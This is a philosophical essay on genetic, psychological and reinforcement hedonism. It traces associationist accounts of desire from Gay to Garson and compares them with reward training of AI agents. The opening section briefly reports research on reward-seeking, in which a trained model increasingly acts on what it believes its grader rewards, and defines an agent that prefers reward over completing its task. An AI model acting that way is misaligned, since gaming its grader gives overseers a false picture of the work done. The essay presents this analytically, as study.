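# Genetic hedonism and the goals of reward-trained agents

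## What genetic hedonism claims, and why reward training raises the same question

Genetic hedonism is the view that every desire a person now has, whatever its object, grew out of an earlier desire for pleasure. "Genetic" here has its older sense of "having to do with origins" and does not refer to genes. Psychological hedonism, a bolder and better-known theory of motivation, holds that a person ultimately wants only their own pleasure. Reward training raises a similar question about artificial agents. Engineers train many AI systems with a numerical score called reward, and the trained systems behave as though they had goals. We can ask whether those goals also all come from a single source, and what would follow if they did.

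### Ultimate desires and two kinds of hedonism

A woman wants coins only for a parking meter near the hospital. She wants to park there so she can sit with her sick brother, because she thinks company will help him recover. Philosophers call her desire for coins instrumental. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, defines a desire as instrumental if and only if the person's only reason for having it is a belief that satisfying it will promote the satisfaction of some other desire. All other desires are ultimate. If the woman learns that parking is free today, she will no longer want coins. Her desire for her brother's recovery looks ultimate, because it seems she would still want him to recover even if she stopped believing that his recovery would bring her anything else.

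Because of the word "only" in that definition, if she wants him well for his own sake and also because he owes her money, the desire still counts as ultimate. Garson adds that desires can change over time from instrumental to ultimate, or the other way. If they couldn't, a desire that began as a means to pleasure would have to remain one, and there would be little room for genetic hedonism as a separate view.

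A psychological hedonist would add one more step to the woman's chain of motives. In the encyclopedia article *Hedonism*, Tilley (2012) describes the view as holding that whenever people act on purpose, only a wish for their own pleasure ultimately moves them, with freedom from pain counted as pleasure. On this view, the woman wants her brother well because his recovery would please her or end her worry. Tilley points out that a psychological hedonist can still grant that people help each other and enjoy doing so, want plenty of things besides pleasure as means to it, and are often wrong about their own motives.

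The thesis still has to hold in every case, which is hard to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* lists the standard counterexamples, including a parent who wants a child to have a good start in life for the child's sake, a soldier who chooses a painful death to save comrades, and a walker who kicks a stone for no particular reason. Hedonists usually answer by supplying a hidden pleasure, such as the soldier's half-second of satisfaction at being a hero. But being able to tell such a story is no reason to think it true. Nor does it help to argue that success always brings some pleasure, so pleasure must have been the aim. Tilley denies that success always brings pleasure, and argues that a regular result of an action need not be its aim, since James gets a lecture from his mother every time he visits home but does not go home for the lecture.

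Usual counterexamples like these do not refute genetic hedonism, because they concern only what somebody wants now. Tilley defines genetic hedonism as the claim that every desire we now have "arose originally from our desire for pleasure", and stresses that it concerns the origin of desires and not their objects. A genetic hedonist can therefore accept that the woman wants her brother well for his sake, and that the soldier died only for the comrades. On this view, many of our desires may be neither egoistic nor concerned with pleasure. To refute genetic hedonism, one would need a desire that did not arise from wanting pleasure, such as one that a person was born with or acquired in some other way.

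Tilley's definition has to exempt the desire for pleasure itself, which cannot have arisen from itself. It also traces every other desire back to a *desire* for pleasure, rather than to pleasure. A child might try a new food without expecting anything of it, like the taste, and want the food from then on. Pleasure shaped that desire, but the child need not have wanted pleasure beforehand. Strictly, this history does not fit the definition, though it closely resembles histories that do. The distinction seems pedantic for people, but it matters much more for machines.

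### Training on a reward signal

The language of pleasure has been part of machine learning from the start. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a retrospective by one of the field's founders, cites a 1948 report in which Alan Turing described a "pleasure-pain system". When Turing's machine had no settled action for a situation, it would choose one at random and record the choice tentatively. A pain stimulus cancelled all the tentative entries, and a pleasure stimulus made them permanent. Barto's own work began in the late 1970s with a project to assess the physiologist Harry Klopf's hypothesis that individual neurons are hedonists, each working to maximise a local analogue of pleasure. Klopf was applying psychology's law of effect to single cells. Edward Thorndike stated in 1911 that, under this law, responses closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation,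 and so more likely to recur in it.

Present-day reinforcement learning, the family of methods that trains agents on reward, keeps this idea but drops most of the psychology. For example, a simulated mouse might be trained to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The mouse's behaviour comes from a policy, a learned rule that turns what the agent observes into actions. In a modern system, the policy is a neural network whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. At first these numbers are arbitrary and the mouse wanders. After a batch of attempts, a separate piece of code gives each one a score, called the reward signal, such as 1 if the mouse reached the cheese and 0 if it did not. The training program then slightly adjusts the network's numbers so that the moves made in high-scoring attempts become more likely in similar positions, and the moves made in low-scoring attempts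 less likely. After enough rounds, the mouse heads for the cheese.

Barto distinguishes reward learning from learning by correction. The reward signal is an evaluation, and producing it need not require knowing what the right move would have been. Whatever produces the signal may not even have access to the agent's moves, only to their consequences. After language models learn to predict text, developers train them in much the same way, using grades on their answers as the reward.

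### What it means to say that an agent has a goal

Whether the trained mouse *wants* the cheese depends on what counts as wanting. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means ascribing goals and beliefs to a system where doing so helps to describe and predict it. An operator takes this stance when asking what an AI agent that booked the wrong flight was trying to do. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a formal version from MacDermott and colleagues, in which a system's behaviour is directed at a goal to the extent that one can predict it well by assuming the system is optimising for that goal. A pattern of choices that holds up across situations is better evidence of a goal than a single successful run. If somebody moves the cheese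 or blocks a corridor and the mouse still reaches the cheese, that is some evidence that the cheese is its goal.

Some definitions of a goal require more than a pattern of behaviour. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) describe a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. A mouse that has only memorised a sequence of left and right turns has no goal in this sense, even if the turns reliably lead it to food.

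The two approaches can work together. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, steer through small grids towards a goal square. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no statistically significant difference to how well the model moved. Probes, which are small classifiers that read information off a network's internal activity, recovered a coarse map with the model's own position and the goal's location on it. So far this looks like a goal by both standards. Then the experimenters added a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves in those grids went towards it. A stable goal can evidently coexist with a pull towards something irrelevant. (The model got its goal from written instructions,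 so the experiment is about recognising a goal and has no bearing on how training might produce one.)

Arghal and colleagues concede that nobody has an established method for attributing goals to such systems, and Rajcic and Søgaard think the problem is more fundamental. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, whether it wants cheese now or at some point, and whether its goal is really to stave off hunger. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and that a measure can only indicate how well some formal model fits the system. They may well be right, but such systems can still be compared with people, because the notion of a human desire is hardly better defined. Garson, whose whole argument depends on desires, disclaims any special theory of what a desire is. The loose notion of a goal as a stable pattern of choices, perhaps with an internal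 representation behind it, is probably enough for the comparison. Fine distinctions between goals do matter in the training maze, where reaching the cheese and scoring 1 always happen together, so an observer cannot tell from the mouse's behavior there which of the two it is after.

### Matching pleasure with reward

In this comparison, reward takes the place of pleasure, and an agent's goals after training take the place of a person's acquired desires. The counterpart of psychological hedonism is the view that trained agents ultimately want reward and treat their tasks as means to it. An agent that fits this description and would choose reward over completing the task is a reward-seeker. The counterpart of genetic hedonism is less restrictive. On that view, the mouse may want only the cheese, but it came to want it because of reward.

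Reinforcement learning has a similarly sweeping doctrine, the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as the maximisation of a reward signal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the field's dogmas. It sounds like psychological hedonism, but it is a thesis about how one may *describe* a goal, and it leaves open what any particular trained agent pursues.

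De Font-Reaulx's (2026) talk *Evidentialism about Reward* probably comes closest to making the comparison, though in the opposite direction, by asking what, if anything, reward corresponds to in people. Theorists want reward to do two jobs: supply the simple signals that update a learner, and be the target at which the learner aims. If innate signals from food, sex and bodily harm did both, science and love would be mere means to more of those signals, which de Font-Reaulx recognises as the familiar objection to psychological hedonism. The talk avoids this objection by separating the two jobs and treating reward signals as evidence about a quantity of value that the mind represents and pursues. Signals from the retina similarly inform us about distance, although we perceive the distance and not the retina. The separation is useful whether or not one accepts this account of people, because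 what changes a learner can differ from what the learner pursues.

The comparison has an obvious gap. Pleasure is something a person feels, while a reward signal is a number in a training program that nothing has to feel and that the agent usually does not even observe. The forum post *Models Don't "Get Reward"* argues against comparing reward training to teaching a dog to sit by giving it biscuits. The program collects the agent's attempts, scores them afterwards, and changes the agent's parameters, without ever giving the agent anything. A better analogy is a breeder who asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the rest. Over time, this produces a dog that sits on command without any dog having been given a biscuit.

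An agent can still learn about reward by other means. For example, some of the text that language models train on is about how developers train them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that over one training run of OpenAI's o3, the model's behaviour depended increasingly on what it believed its grader rewarded. They call this reward-seeking. Their use of the term is broader than the definition above because it includes models that pursue the grader's approval only as a means to something else.

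The comparison also assumes that pleasure does for humans what reward does for a trained agent, which is uncertain. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) distinguishes learning from both liking and wanting. Once an animal has learned that a cue announces food, the brain chemical dopamine, which many researchers link to learning from reward, spikes at the cue, whereas the pleasure comes mainly from eating. *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, a conference poster, calls the relationship between pleasure and reward uncertain and raises the possibility that humans have several reward functions, or none. The earlier point about Tilley's definition also matters here, because genetic hedonism begins with a creature that already desires pleasure, whereas the untrained mouse desires nothing, not even reward. If its later goals come from reward, they do so in the way the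 child's taste for the new food comes from pleasure, without depending on an earlier desire.

### Three claims

"It all comes down to pleasure" can mean several things, and Tilley shows how an argument can shift from one meaning to another. Some egoists argue that we care about other people only because such caring helped our genes spread, so the caring is really selfish. Tilley answers that a desire may exist only because of some consequence without being a desire for that consequence. What a desire is about, what keeps it in existence, and how it first arose are three separate matters.

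That leaves three claims that apply to both people and trained agents. The *origin claim* is that pleasure, or reward, produced a given goal. Genetic hedonism makes a strict form of this claim, that every human desire starts from a desire for pleasure. The *maintenance claim* is that pleasure or reward keeps the goal in place, which is roughly the hedonism Garson defends. The *content claim* is that the goal is about pleasure or reward, as psychological hedonists hold of all ultimate desires.

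We can ask whether the woman at the parking meter's concern for her brother grew out of a wish for pleasure, whether it would fade if it stopped bringing her pleasure, and whether she is seeking her own pleasure when she sits with him. Similarly, we can ask whether reward produced the mouse's pursuit of the cheese, whether that pursuit would last through further training that no longer rewarded it, and whether the mouse is after the cheese or the number.

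## How a desire for pleasure could produce other desires

A genetic hedonist has to explain how someone who at first wanted only pleasure could come to want money, knowledge or a brother's recovery for its own sake. Eighteenth-century British writers explained this by the association of ideas. When a person often experiences two things together, the thought of one comes to bring up the thought of the other. John Stuart Mill later gave the theory its best-known form. The theory explains some desires quite well, but whether it could explain all of them depends largely on what people want to begin with.

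### From means to end

John Gay, a clergyman, described how a desire for pleasure could produce other desires in a short essay of 1731, the *Preliminary Dissertation Concerning the Fundamental Principle of Virtue or Morality*. He was answering Francis Hutcheson, who thought that human nature includes a moral sense and a concern for others that doesn't come from self-interest. Gay agreed that people approve of virtue without calculating what they will get from it, but thought this was an acquired habit. His main example was the love of money. Infants don't want money, but people later notice what it can do for them, begin to enjoy having it, and so want more of it. In time they associate money directly with happiness, without thinking of the steps between, and some end up sacrificing their happiness for money they never intend to spend. Gay added that the association can survive after the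 person has forgotten what first produced it. He explained the love of fame, knowledge, building and planting in the same way. In *John Gay and the Birth of Utilitarianism*, Lustila (2018) reads him as explaining benevolence similarly, with people coming to care about others' happiness by associating the idea of it with their own.

The physician David Hartley developed this suggestion into a complete theory of psychology. In *Hartley's Theory of the Human Mind*, Joseph Priestley's edition of his work, Hartley recalls learning about eighteen years earlier that Gay thought association could account for all our intellectual pleasures and pains. Hartley's *Observations on Man* (1749) starts from the pleasures and pains of the senses and derives six further kinds from them, including those of ambition, sympathy and the moral sense. The moral sense matures last because it draws on the greatest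 variety of associations, as an old magazine essay in the Nineteenth-Century Serials Edition explains. Sympathy starts earlier, in childhood. Hartley observed that when several children grow up together, whatever hurts or disappoints one usually affects the others too, so the signs of another child's distress become painful in themselves. He thought association both proved that "pure disinterested benevolence" exists and explained where it comes from, so he did not conclude that sympathy is disguised selfishness.

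Mill discussed the miser again in chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861). Money, he wrote, is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and its worth lies only in what it buys. Yet many people would rather have it than spend it, and their desire for it can keep growing while their desires for the things it could buy fade. Mill thought the desire for virtue could develop in the same way. People first value virtue because it leads to pleasure and protects them from pain, and some come to want it for itself.

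Set out in steps, the argument that these writers share, with some differences of wording, is this:

1. A person's first desires are all for pleasure, counting freedom from pain as pleasure.
2. The person finds that other things bring pleasure, and wants them as means to it.
3. With repetition, the thought of such a thing becomes so closely linked with pleasure that the person comes to want the thing itself.
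4. The new desire persists even when the person no longer believes that the thing will bring pleasure.

These steps describe how a desire for pleasure *could* produce another desire. Genetic hedonism also claims that every other desire arose this way, which the example of the miser doesn't show. A defender has to supply a history of association for each apparent exception. Such histories are about as easy to invent as the hidden pleasures that psychological hedonists attribute to dying soldiers, and inventing one is not evidence that it happened.

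### Whether the first desires are for pleasure

In his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), published five years before Gay's essay, the Anglican bishop Joseph Butler gave the classic argument against hedonism, the view that people want only their own pleasure. His argument also bears on what people could have wanted first. Butler pointed out that we enjoy eating food and would not enjoy swallowing a stone, because we have an appetite for food and none for stones. The enjoyment depends on a desire for the food itself. If every pleasure depended in this way on a desire for something else, no creature could start out wanting only pleasure, because there would not yet be any pleasure for it to want.

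A story about Abraham Lincoln makes the same point. Lincoln was telling a fellow passenger on a coach that all good deeds are selfish when they passed a sow whose piglets were drowning in a slough. He stopped the coach, ran back and lifted them out. When the passenger asked how this was selfish, Lincoln answered that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them there. Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, replies that saving the piglets could not have given Lincoln peace of mind unless he already cared what happened to them. Similarly, suppose a soldier sacrifices himself to avoid years of guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on egoism suggests that the guilt may itself presuppose a desire to do what is right, which is not a desire for his own benefit.

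In *Hedonism and Butler's Stone* (1992), the philosopher Elliott Sober identified a gap in Butler's argument against psychological hedonism. Even if eating is pleasant because I desire food, I may desire food only because I want pleasure. A genetic hedonist can reply more simply that Lincoln did care about the pigs for their own sake, but came to care through earlier associations, perhaps like those of Hartley's children. This reply works for any desire except the first. If pleasure comes only from satisfying desires, tracing them back must eventually lead to a desire for something other than pleasure.

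The genetic hedonist needs some pleasures that do not depend on any earlier desire, and such pleasures do seem to exist. Feinberg distinguishes the satisfaction of getting what one wanted from pleasure as a quality of certain sensations, such as sweetness or the warmth of a bath. Someone can enjoy a sweet taste without having wanted anything sweet. Henry Sidgwick, who rejected psychological hedonism, conceded in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that many pleasures of sight, hearing and smell came to him with no noticeable connection to an earlier desire. He thought it conceivable that our primary desires were only for pleasures like these.

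The same distinction weakens one of Feinberg's examples. He imagines a man, Jones, who has no interest in knowledge, nature, art, sport, work or other people, and wants only to be happy. Feinberg concludes that Jones will never be happy, because happiness comes to people who are pursuing something else. That sounds right for an adult, but an infant with interests as narrow as Jones's would still enjoy milk and warmth, and could learn to want other things from those pleasures. To make the example work, Feinberg has to stipulate that Jones gets nothing from even the sun except sunburn.

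Butler's argument therefore leaves it possible that our first desires were for pleasure, though this is doubtful. In an appendix to *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argued that hunger and thirst come before any enjoyment and are directed at food and drink themselves. Eating then turns out to be pleasant, and this pleasure may become the object of a second, self-interested desire. On this account, the gourmet's desire derives from ordinary hunger. Feinberg's description of his own habits fits this. When he is hungry he usually wants the steak and potatoes, and he seeks out tastes for their own sake mainly at expensive restaurants. Newborn babies also give Hume some support, since they search for a nipple and suck before they have ever tasted milk. A hedonist can reply that a hungry baby wants relief from discomfort, or that it is acting on a reflex and does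 not yet want anything. Either reply could be true, but neither is evidence that the baby wants pleasure.

Hedonists of Sidgwick's day also answered the usual counterexamples by claiming that all our *original* impulses aimed at pleasure and that association produced the rest, which amounts to genetic hedonism. Sidgwick found no evidence for this. As far as he could tell, children have both desires for pleasure and impulses towards other things, much as adults do. If anything, children aim at pleasure less often, because they act more from instinct and reflect less. Earlier in development, the two kinds of impulse become hard to tell apart, but he saw no reason to identify the vague early impulse with either of the kinds that develop from it. Sidgwick seems right about the first step of the argument. Even if that step holds for a taste for sweets, it probably fails for hunger, and one counterexample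 refutes a thesis about every desire.

### Pleasure as a cause and pleasure as an object

The idea that desire starts from pleasure is appealing partly because it is ambiguous, as G. E. Moore explained in *Principia Ethica* (1903) with the example of a glass of port. When I think of drinking the port, the thought pleases me, and this pleasure helps to make me want the wine. Moore was willing to allow that pleasure of this kind is among the causes of every desire, but the object of my desire is still the wine. He distinguished "a pleasant thought" from "the thought of a pleasure", and held that pleasure is the object of a desire only when the person is thinking of the pleasure. He also noted that a desire for pleasure alone would not lead anyone to the port in particular.

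The pleasure in Moore's example occurs at the moment of wanting. Past pleasures matter more for a theory about origins, and the same distinction applies to them. A child who tries mango, enjoys it and wants it from then on may never have wanted pleasure. To fit Tilley's definition, she would have to have wanted something that would taste good, learned that mango does, wanted mango for that reason, and later come to want it for itself. In principle, an observer could distinguish the two histories by offering her a peach she liked equally well, since she should be just as happy with it if she wanted mango only as a means to a pleasant taste. But this test would work only before she came to want mango for itself, and by adulthood there would be no sign of which history had occurred.

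The definition also requires a very young child to want pleasure as such, apart from any particular pleasant thing, which is a rather sophisticated desire. A hedonist might answer that a child who tends to prolong or repeat pleasant experiences already wants pleasure, whether or not she has any concept of it. That is a reasonable way to use the word "want", and it makes genetic hedonism much easier to believe. But any creature that tends to repeat what it found pleasant would then have a desire for pleasure. The thesis would add almost nothing to the observation that creatures learn from pleasure and pain, and would scarcely be a theory of what anyone originally wanted. The version that requires a desire for pleasure as such is more interesting, but it is probably false of infants.

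### How wanting passes from one thing to another

People learn that various things bring pleasure, but it is less clear that each person has to learn this at first hand. Gay conceded that we take many of our associations from others, and come to like or hate things because we see other people do so. A boy who grows up among people obsessed with honour may want honour before it has ever brought him anything. Gay could reply that copying one's elders is pleasant, or that children learn early that it benefits them. But then the boy's pleasure came from the copying, and he never went through a stage of wanting honour because it was pleasant.

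Malice is harder to explain. Butler observed that malice is no more self-interested than kindness, and Feinberg adds that people have given up their lives to injure others about as often as to save them. An associationist would have to find a time when harming someone relieved the malicious person's own pain. This is easy to imagine for a bullied child who finally hits back, but much harder for someone who hates people they have never met.

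Moral education gives the theory more support. Feinberg accepts that parents probably cannot teach morality without reward and punishment. He also thinks they have succeeded only when the child does right because it is right, since a child who behaves only for the reward may stop once sure that nobody will find out. Mill had already argued that to give someone a will to be virtuous, an educator must make that person associate doing right with pleasure and doing wrong with pain. If the child later behaves well when nobody is looking, something like what Gay and Mill described has probably happened.

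Gay's explanation leaves room for doubt about whether people acquire new ultimate desires in this way. He pointed out that in reasoning we rarely trace a claim back to first principles, and stop once we reach something we take to be established. Likewise, when we act, we look no further once we see that something serves a known or presumed means to happiness. Gay called these stopping points "resting places". But someone who has stopped checking may still want the thing only as a means. By Garson's definition, the miser's desire for money remains instrumental as long as its only basis is a belief that money will serve some other desire, however long ago the miser last thought about it. To find out whether the desire has another basis, we would have to remove the belief. Suppose a miser learns that she has a month to live, and that nobody will be allowed to inherit or spend what she leaves.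 If she stops caring about her savings, she wanted them only as a means, but if she spends the month trying to add to them, she wants money for itself. Mill's remark about misers whose desire grows as their other desires fade suggests that some would go on saving.

Mill defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, but then obscured the point by saying that money and virtue become parts of a person's happiness. Moore ridiculed this, asking whether Mill meant that the actual coins were in the miser's mind as part of a pleasant feeling. Mill needed the phrase because his proof in the same chapter that only happiness is good assumes that people desire nothing else for its own sake. Tilley considers that premise doubtful, along with the claim that happiness is nothing but pleasure. If people come to want money or virtue for its own sake, as Mill's examples suggest, the premise is false.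 Genetic hedonists don't need the proof, so they can keep the examples without claiming that money and virtue become parts of happiness.

Association might make the thought of money pleasant without making anyone want money. But a pleasant thought can cause a desire for whatever it is about. In Moore's example, which he used to argue against Mill, the thought of port produces a desire for port. Similarly, years of spending make the thought of money pleasant, and that pleasant thought then produces a desire for money.

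This account can't easily explain why the transfer is so selective. A commuter may buy a train ticket every working day for thirty years without growing fond of tickets, and the woman at the parking meter will not start treasuring coins however often she visits the hospital. Mill's partial answer was that money, power and fame help with nearly everything else a person wants, so people come to associate them strongly with all of it, whereas a ticket is good for only one journey. But some people develop a passion for things with hardly any use, such as old stamps or the numbers painted on locomotives. Perhaps people differ from the start in what they are ready to become attached to. If so, pleasure is at most part of the explanation for such desires.

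### Desires that outlive their reasons

Sidgwick thought it would make little difference to his argument if all these difficulties had answers and every desire did begin with a wish for pleasure. He claimed that people do not *now* want only pleasure, and that some have impulses towards virtue that conflict with their desire for their own pleasure. He wrote that whether everyone once wanted only pleasure is irrelevant to ethics unless one assumes that people ought to conform to the original pattern of their desires, and he doubted that any hedonist would openly defend that assumption. Feinberg similarly argues that whether a motive is selfish depends on what it aims at, not where it came from.

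Genetic hedonists can accept all of this because their theory allows the object of a desire to change, but psychological hedonists cannot. Their best answer to Butler and Hume, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Hedonism* explains, is that people want esteem, knowledge or another person's good only because they think it may bring them pleasure. If so, a person who stopped thinking this would lose the desire. Genetic hedonists expect at least some of these desires to survive, so the two theories make opposite predictions about the dying miser. *Hedonism* also notes that even designing a study to tell which motives depend on such thoughts would be a serious challenge, which may be why both sides have relied so heavily on the example of the miser.

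In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but become independent of them. One of his examples is a man who first went to sea to earn a living and grew to love it. He is now a rich banker and no longer needs the work, but he still longs for the sea. Another is a good workman who can't bring himself to do a careless job, even though his income and other people's praise no longer depend on careful work. Allport called the link between such a motive and its source historical, and compared the motive to a tree that is no longer fed by the seed it grew from.

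He also cited an experiment in which a researcher repeatedly put collodion, a sticky liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears, which made them scratch. A month later these rats still scratched more than untreated ones, though no collodion remained and their ears showed no injury when examined. This is weaker evidence than the banker's case, because it may show only that a habit outlasts its cause. Mill had noted that people can go on willing something from habit after the desire that first led them to it has weakened, and he did not count the habit as a desire. One way to tell a desire from a habit is to see whether the person or animal finds new means to the same object when circumstances change. The banker might do so by buying a boat or moving to the coast, while the rats only kept scratching.

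But the banker presumably still enjoys the sea. He longs for it though he no longer needs the wages, and perhaps no longer believes that going to sea would be useful, but nobody knows whether he would still long for it if he stopped enjoying it. If every voyage from now on left him seasick and bored, and he gradually stopped longing for the sea, his desire would have been independent of its original purpose but still dependent on pleasure, as we would expect from Garson's reinforcement hedonism. Allport's examples support the last step of the associationists' argument, in which a desire outlasts the belief that formed it, but they do not establish that a desire could last without pleasure.

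### Slote's argument from learning theory

Behaviourist psychologists such as Clark Hull and B. F. Skinner rejected functional autonomy, and Michael Slote (1964) argued in *An Empirical Basis for Psychological Egoism* that this might support egoism, the view that people ultimately pursue only their own interests. In the theories Slote discusses, people start with a few unlearned drives, such as hunger, thirst, sleep and sex, which he calls basically "selfish", and acquire all other motives from these through laws of reinforcement. A child who regularly gets fed when his mother is near comes to want her near, and a wish to please her might develop from that. Learned motives never become independent of the basic drives in these theories, so a motive that stops helping to satisfy those drives should eventually fade. Slote argued that psychological egoism might have a basis in fact if this were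 true of all our unselfish motives.

Slote's argument is better than the older arguments for egoism in that it depends on evidence, while they mostly depended on confusions about words. But it supports genetic hedonism less than it seems to, because the basic drives in it are not desires for pleasure. Hunger is a desire for food, as Butler and Hume both insisted. It may not even be selfish, since a hungry person need not be thinking about their own good. At most, the argument would show that all our desires come from a few bodily needs.

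It is also hard to derive egoism from Slote's argument. Tilley's reply to the argument from genes applies here too. Kindness might fade if it stopped leading to food, sleep or sex and still be an ultimate desire for another person's good, which egoists deny anyone has. One could answer on Slote's behalf that the dependence still matters, because you would want to know if your friend's concern for you would disappear once it stopped getting him dinner. That seems fair, but it is a worry about how long his concern would last, and it gives us no reason to think he cares about you only as a way to get dinner.

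The psychology behind the argument has not held up well either. In *The Nature of Love* (1958), Harry Harlow described raising infant monkeys with two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. For some of the infants, only the wire mother gave milk. If attachment came from feeding, those infants should have preferred the wire mother, but they spent far more time clinging to the cloth one. Sober and David Sloan Wilson have since argued, on evolutionary grounds, that human parents probably care about their children for the children's own sake.

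Harlow's cloth mothers are less of a problem for hedonists than for Hull, because clinging to something soft may itself be pleasant, and a hedonist can add it to sweetness and warmth on the list of original pleasures. A 1950 experiment by Harlow and two colleagues is harder for hedonists to explain. They gave monkeys a mechanical puzzle made of pins, hooks and hasps, and the monkeys learned to take it apart and kept doing so day after day, with no food or other reward. The monkeys may well have enjoyed it, as a hedonist can reply, but the pleasure of undoing a hook, unlike that of a sweet taste, seems to depend on first wanting to undo it, which brings back Butler's objection.

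## Three ways a desire can depend on pleasure

Suppose Harlow's monkeys did enjoy taking the puzzle apart. Their enjoyment might explain how they came to want to do it, or why they still wanted to after many days. Or they might have wanted only the enjoyment, and moved the pins and hooks as a means to it. These are three different claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

### A test for each claim

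We can test the origin, maintenance and content claims by asking what would happen to a desire without pleasure, or whether the person would accept pleasure without the thing they desire.

| Claim | Test | Theory that makes the claim quite generally |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Would the desire have arisen without pleasure? | Genetic hedonism, which also requires an earlier *desire* for pleasure |
| Maintenance | Would the desire fade if the pleasure stopped? | Reinforcement hedonism |
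| Content | Would the person trade the object for the pleasure alone? | Psychological hedonism |

All three tests depend on what would happen in circumstances that rarely arise, and the results are easy to misread. A man may have come to love chess because he enjoyed his first games, although he would have taken it up anyway to be like his father. In that case, pleasure still produced his desire. Testing whether pleasure maintains a desire takes time, and the pleasure has to stop while everything else stays the same. If a depressed sailor no longer enjoys the sea or wants to go there, the depression may have caused both changes.

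We could test the content of her desire by offering the woman at the parking meter a pill that gives her exactly the pleasure her brother's recovery would give her, on condition that he stays ill. (The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which supplies any experience its user likes, is the best-known offer of this kind.) If she refuses, a psychological hedonist can reply that the thought of abandoning him hurts her now, so the pill has to remove guilt and worry too. If she accepts, the amount of pleasure matters, because someone who wants both her brother's recovery and her own pleasure might give up the recovery for enough pleasure. But if she doesn't care which she gets when the pleasure is equal, that suggests she wanted only pleasure.

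The philosopher Hugh LaFollette (1988) gives a more everyday version of this test in *The Truth in Psychological Egoism*. Two women each cook a special meal for their husbands and enjoy doing it. One would have cooked the meal even if she had known it would bring her no satisfaction this time, and the other would not. LaFollette adds that a person who helps others only for her own satisfaction would happily stop if she could get the satisfaction some other way.

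Each of the three claims can be true of a desire when the other two are false. Suppose Allport's banker goes on longing for the sea for years after it has stopped pleasing him, even in imagination. Pleasure produced his desire but no longer sustains it, and he wants the sea rather than pleasure. LaFollette's example of a meat-eater who becomes convinced that she ought to be a vegetarian, although she still likes the taste of meat, illustrates the maintenance claim. An argument produced her desire, and she wants to stop eating animals. LaFollette predicts that she will give up unless she comes to find the new diet satisfying, as she probably will after a few months of habit. The content claim alone could be true of an imaginary woman who has never been able to enjoy anything, hears other people talk about pleasure, and wants some for its own sake. She has had no pleasure that could have produced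 or sustained her desire.

### What sustains a desire and what it is for

Pleasure can sustain a desire that is not for pleasure, though people often argue from what sustains a desire to what it is for. If the woman would stop caring about her brother once his company stopped pleasing her, it would not follow that she cares about him for the sake of pleasure. Tilley's reply to the argument from genes applies here too. One could call her concern selfish merely because pleasure sustains it, just as one could call kindness selfish merely because it helps to spread genes. But a desire for somebody else's well-being could be selfish in that sense, so the label would not show that she cares about her brother for the sake of pleasure.

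The maintenance claim has to be about pleasure that someone feels. It can't rest on the truism that people are "satisfied" when they get what they want. In Tilley's example, someone who wants to die by electrocution may get what he wants, but he will feel no pleasure when he does.

LaFollette thought that psychological egoism, though false, contained an insight of this kind. He argued that a person will keep up an activity only if it satisfies what she sees as her own interests. She need not be aiming to satisfy them, and some other activity might satisfy them better. To support this, LaFollette appealed to the law of effect, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett considered part of any adequate explanation of behaviour.

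This thesis is about activities, and it doesn't automatically apply to desires. LaFollette describes two ways his vegetarian might fail. She might persuade herself that the arguments against eating meat were bad all along, or she might go back to eating meat and feel guilty about her weakness. If she feels guilty, she has given up the activity but apparently still wants to live differently, even though acting on that desire never satisfied her.

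### Garson's two kinds of hedonism

Garson says LaFollette's remark prompted his own distinction, which is about desires. According to inferential hedonism, a person wants something other than pleasure only because she believes that getting it will bring her pleasure or be part of it, as someone might think of health as part of happiness. Garson calls this view inferential because the person reasons from her desire for pleasure to the means of getting it. According to reinforcement hedonism, ultimate desires can be for anything, but they persist only because of their association with pleasure, whether or not the person has beliefs about that association. This claim doesn't cover instrumental desires, because beliefs sustain them.

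Garson compares the process to natural selection. At any time a person has a pool of ultimate desires, some perhaps inborn and others acquired. Those that bring pleasure survive and the rest disappear. Garson admits that the comparison is loose, because desires don't reproduce. Reinforcement hedonism leaves open where desires come from, so one can accept it while rejecting genetic hedonism.

The two views make different predictions when a person is wrong about what pleases her. Suppose the woman enjoys sitting with her brother but is convinced that she doesn't. If inferential hedonism is true, she should no longer want to sit with him, but if reinforcement hedonism is true, she should go on wanting to. Now suppose she has stopped enjoying the visits but hasn't noticed. Inferential hedonism predicts that her desire will last as long as her mistake does, and reinforcement hedonism predicts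 that it will weaken anyway. Such cases are hard to find, because people usually have some idea of what they enjoy.

Garson's main reason for rejecting inferential hedonism is Sober and Wilson's evolutionary argument. Natural selection could have made parents look after their children by giving them an ultimate desire for the children's welfare, or by giving them an ultimate desire only for their own pleasure and making childcare pleasant. Both designs use ordinary beliefs and desires, so Sober and Wilson think that they were equally available to evolution and used about the same energy. But the pleasure-seeking design is less reliable, because the parent would stop caring for the child if they stopped believing that childcare is pleasant. The philosopher Stephen Stich objected that the belief might be so firmly held that no evidence could change it. Garson replies that the pleasure-seeking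 design would still have one more part that could fail. The argument gives some support to the view that parents care about their children for the children's sake, but not much, since evolution doesn't always arrive at the more reliable design.

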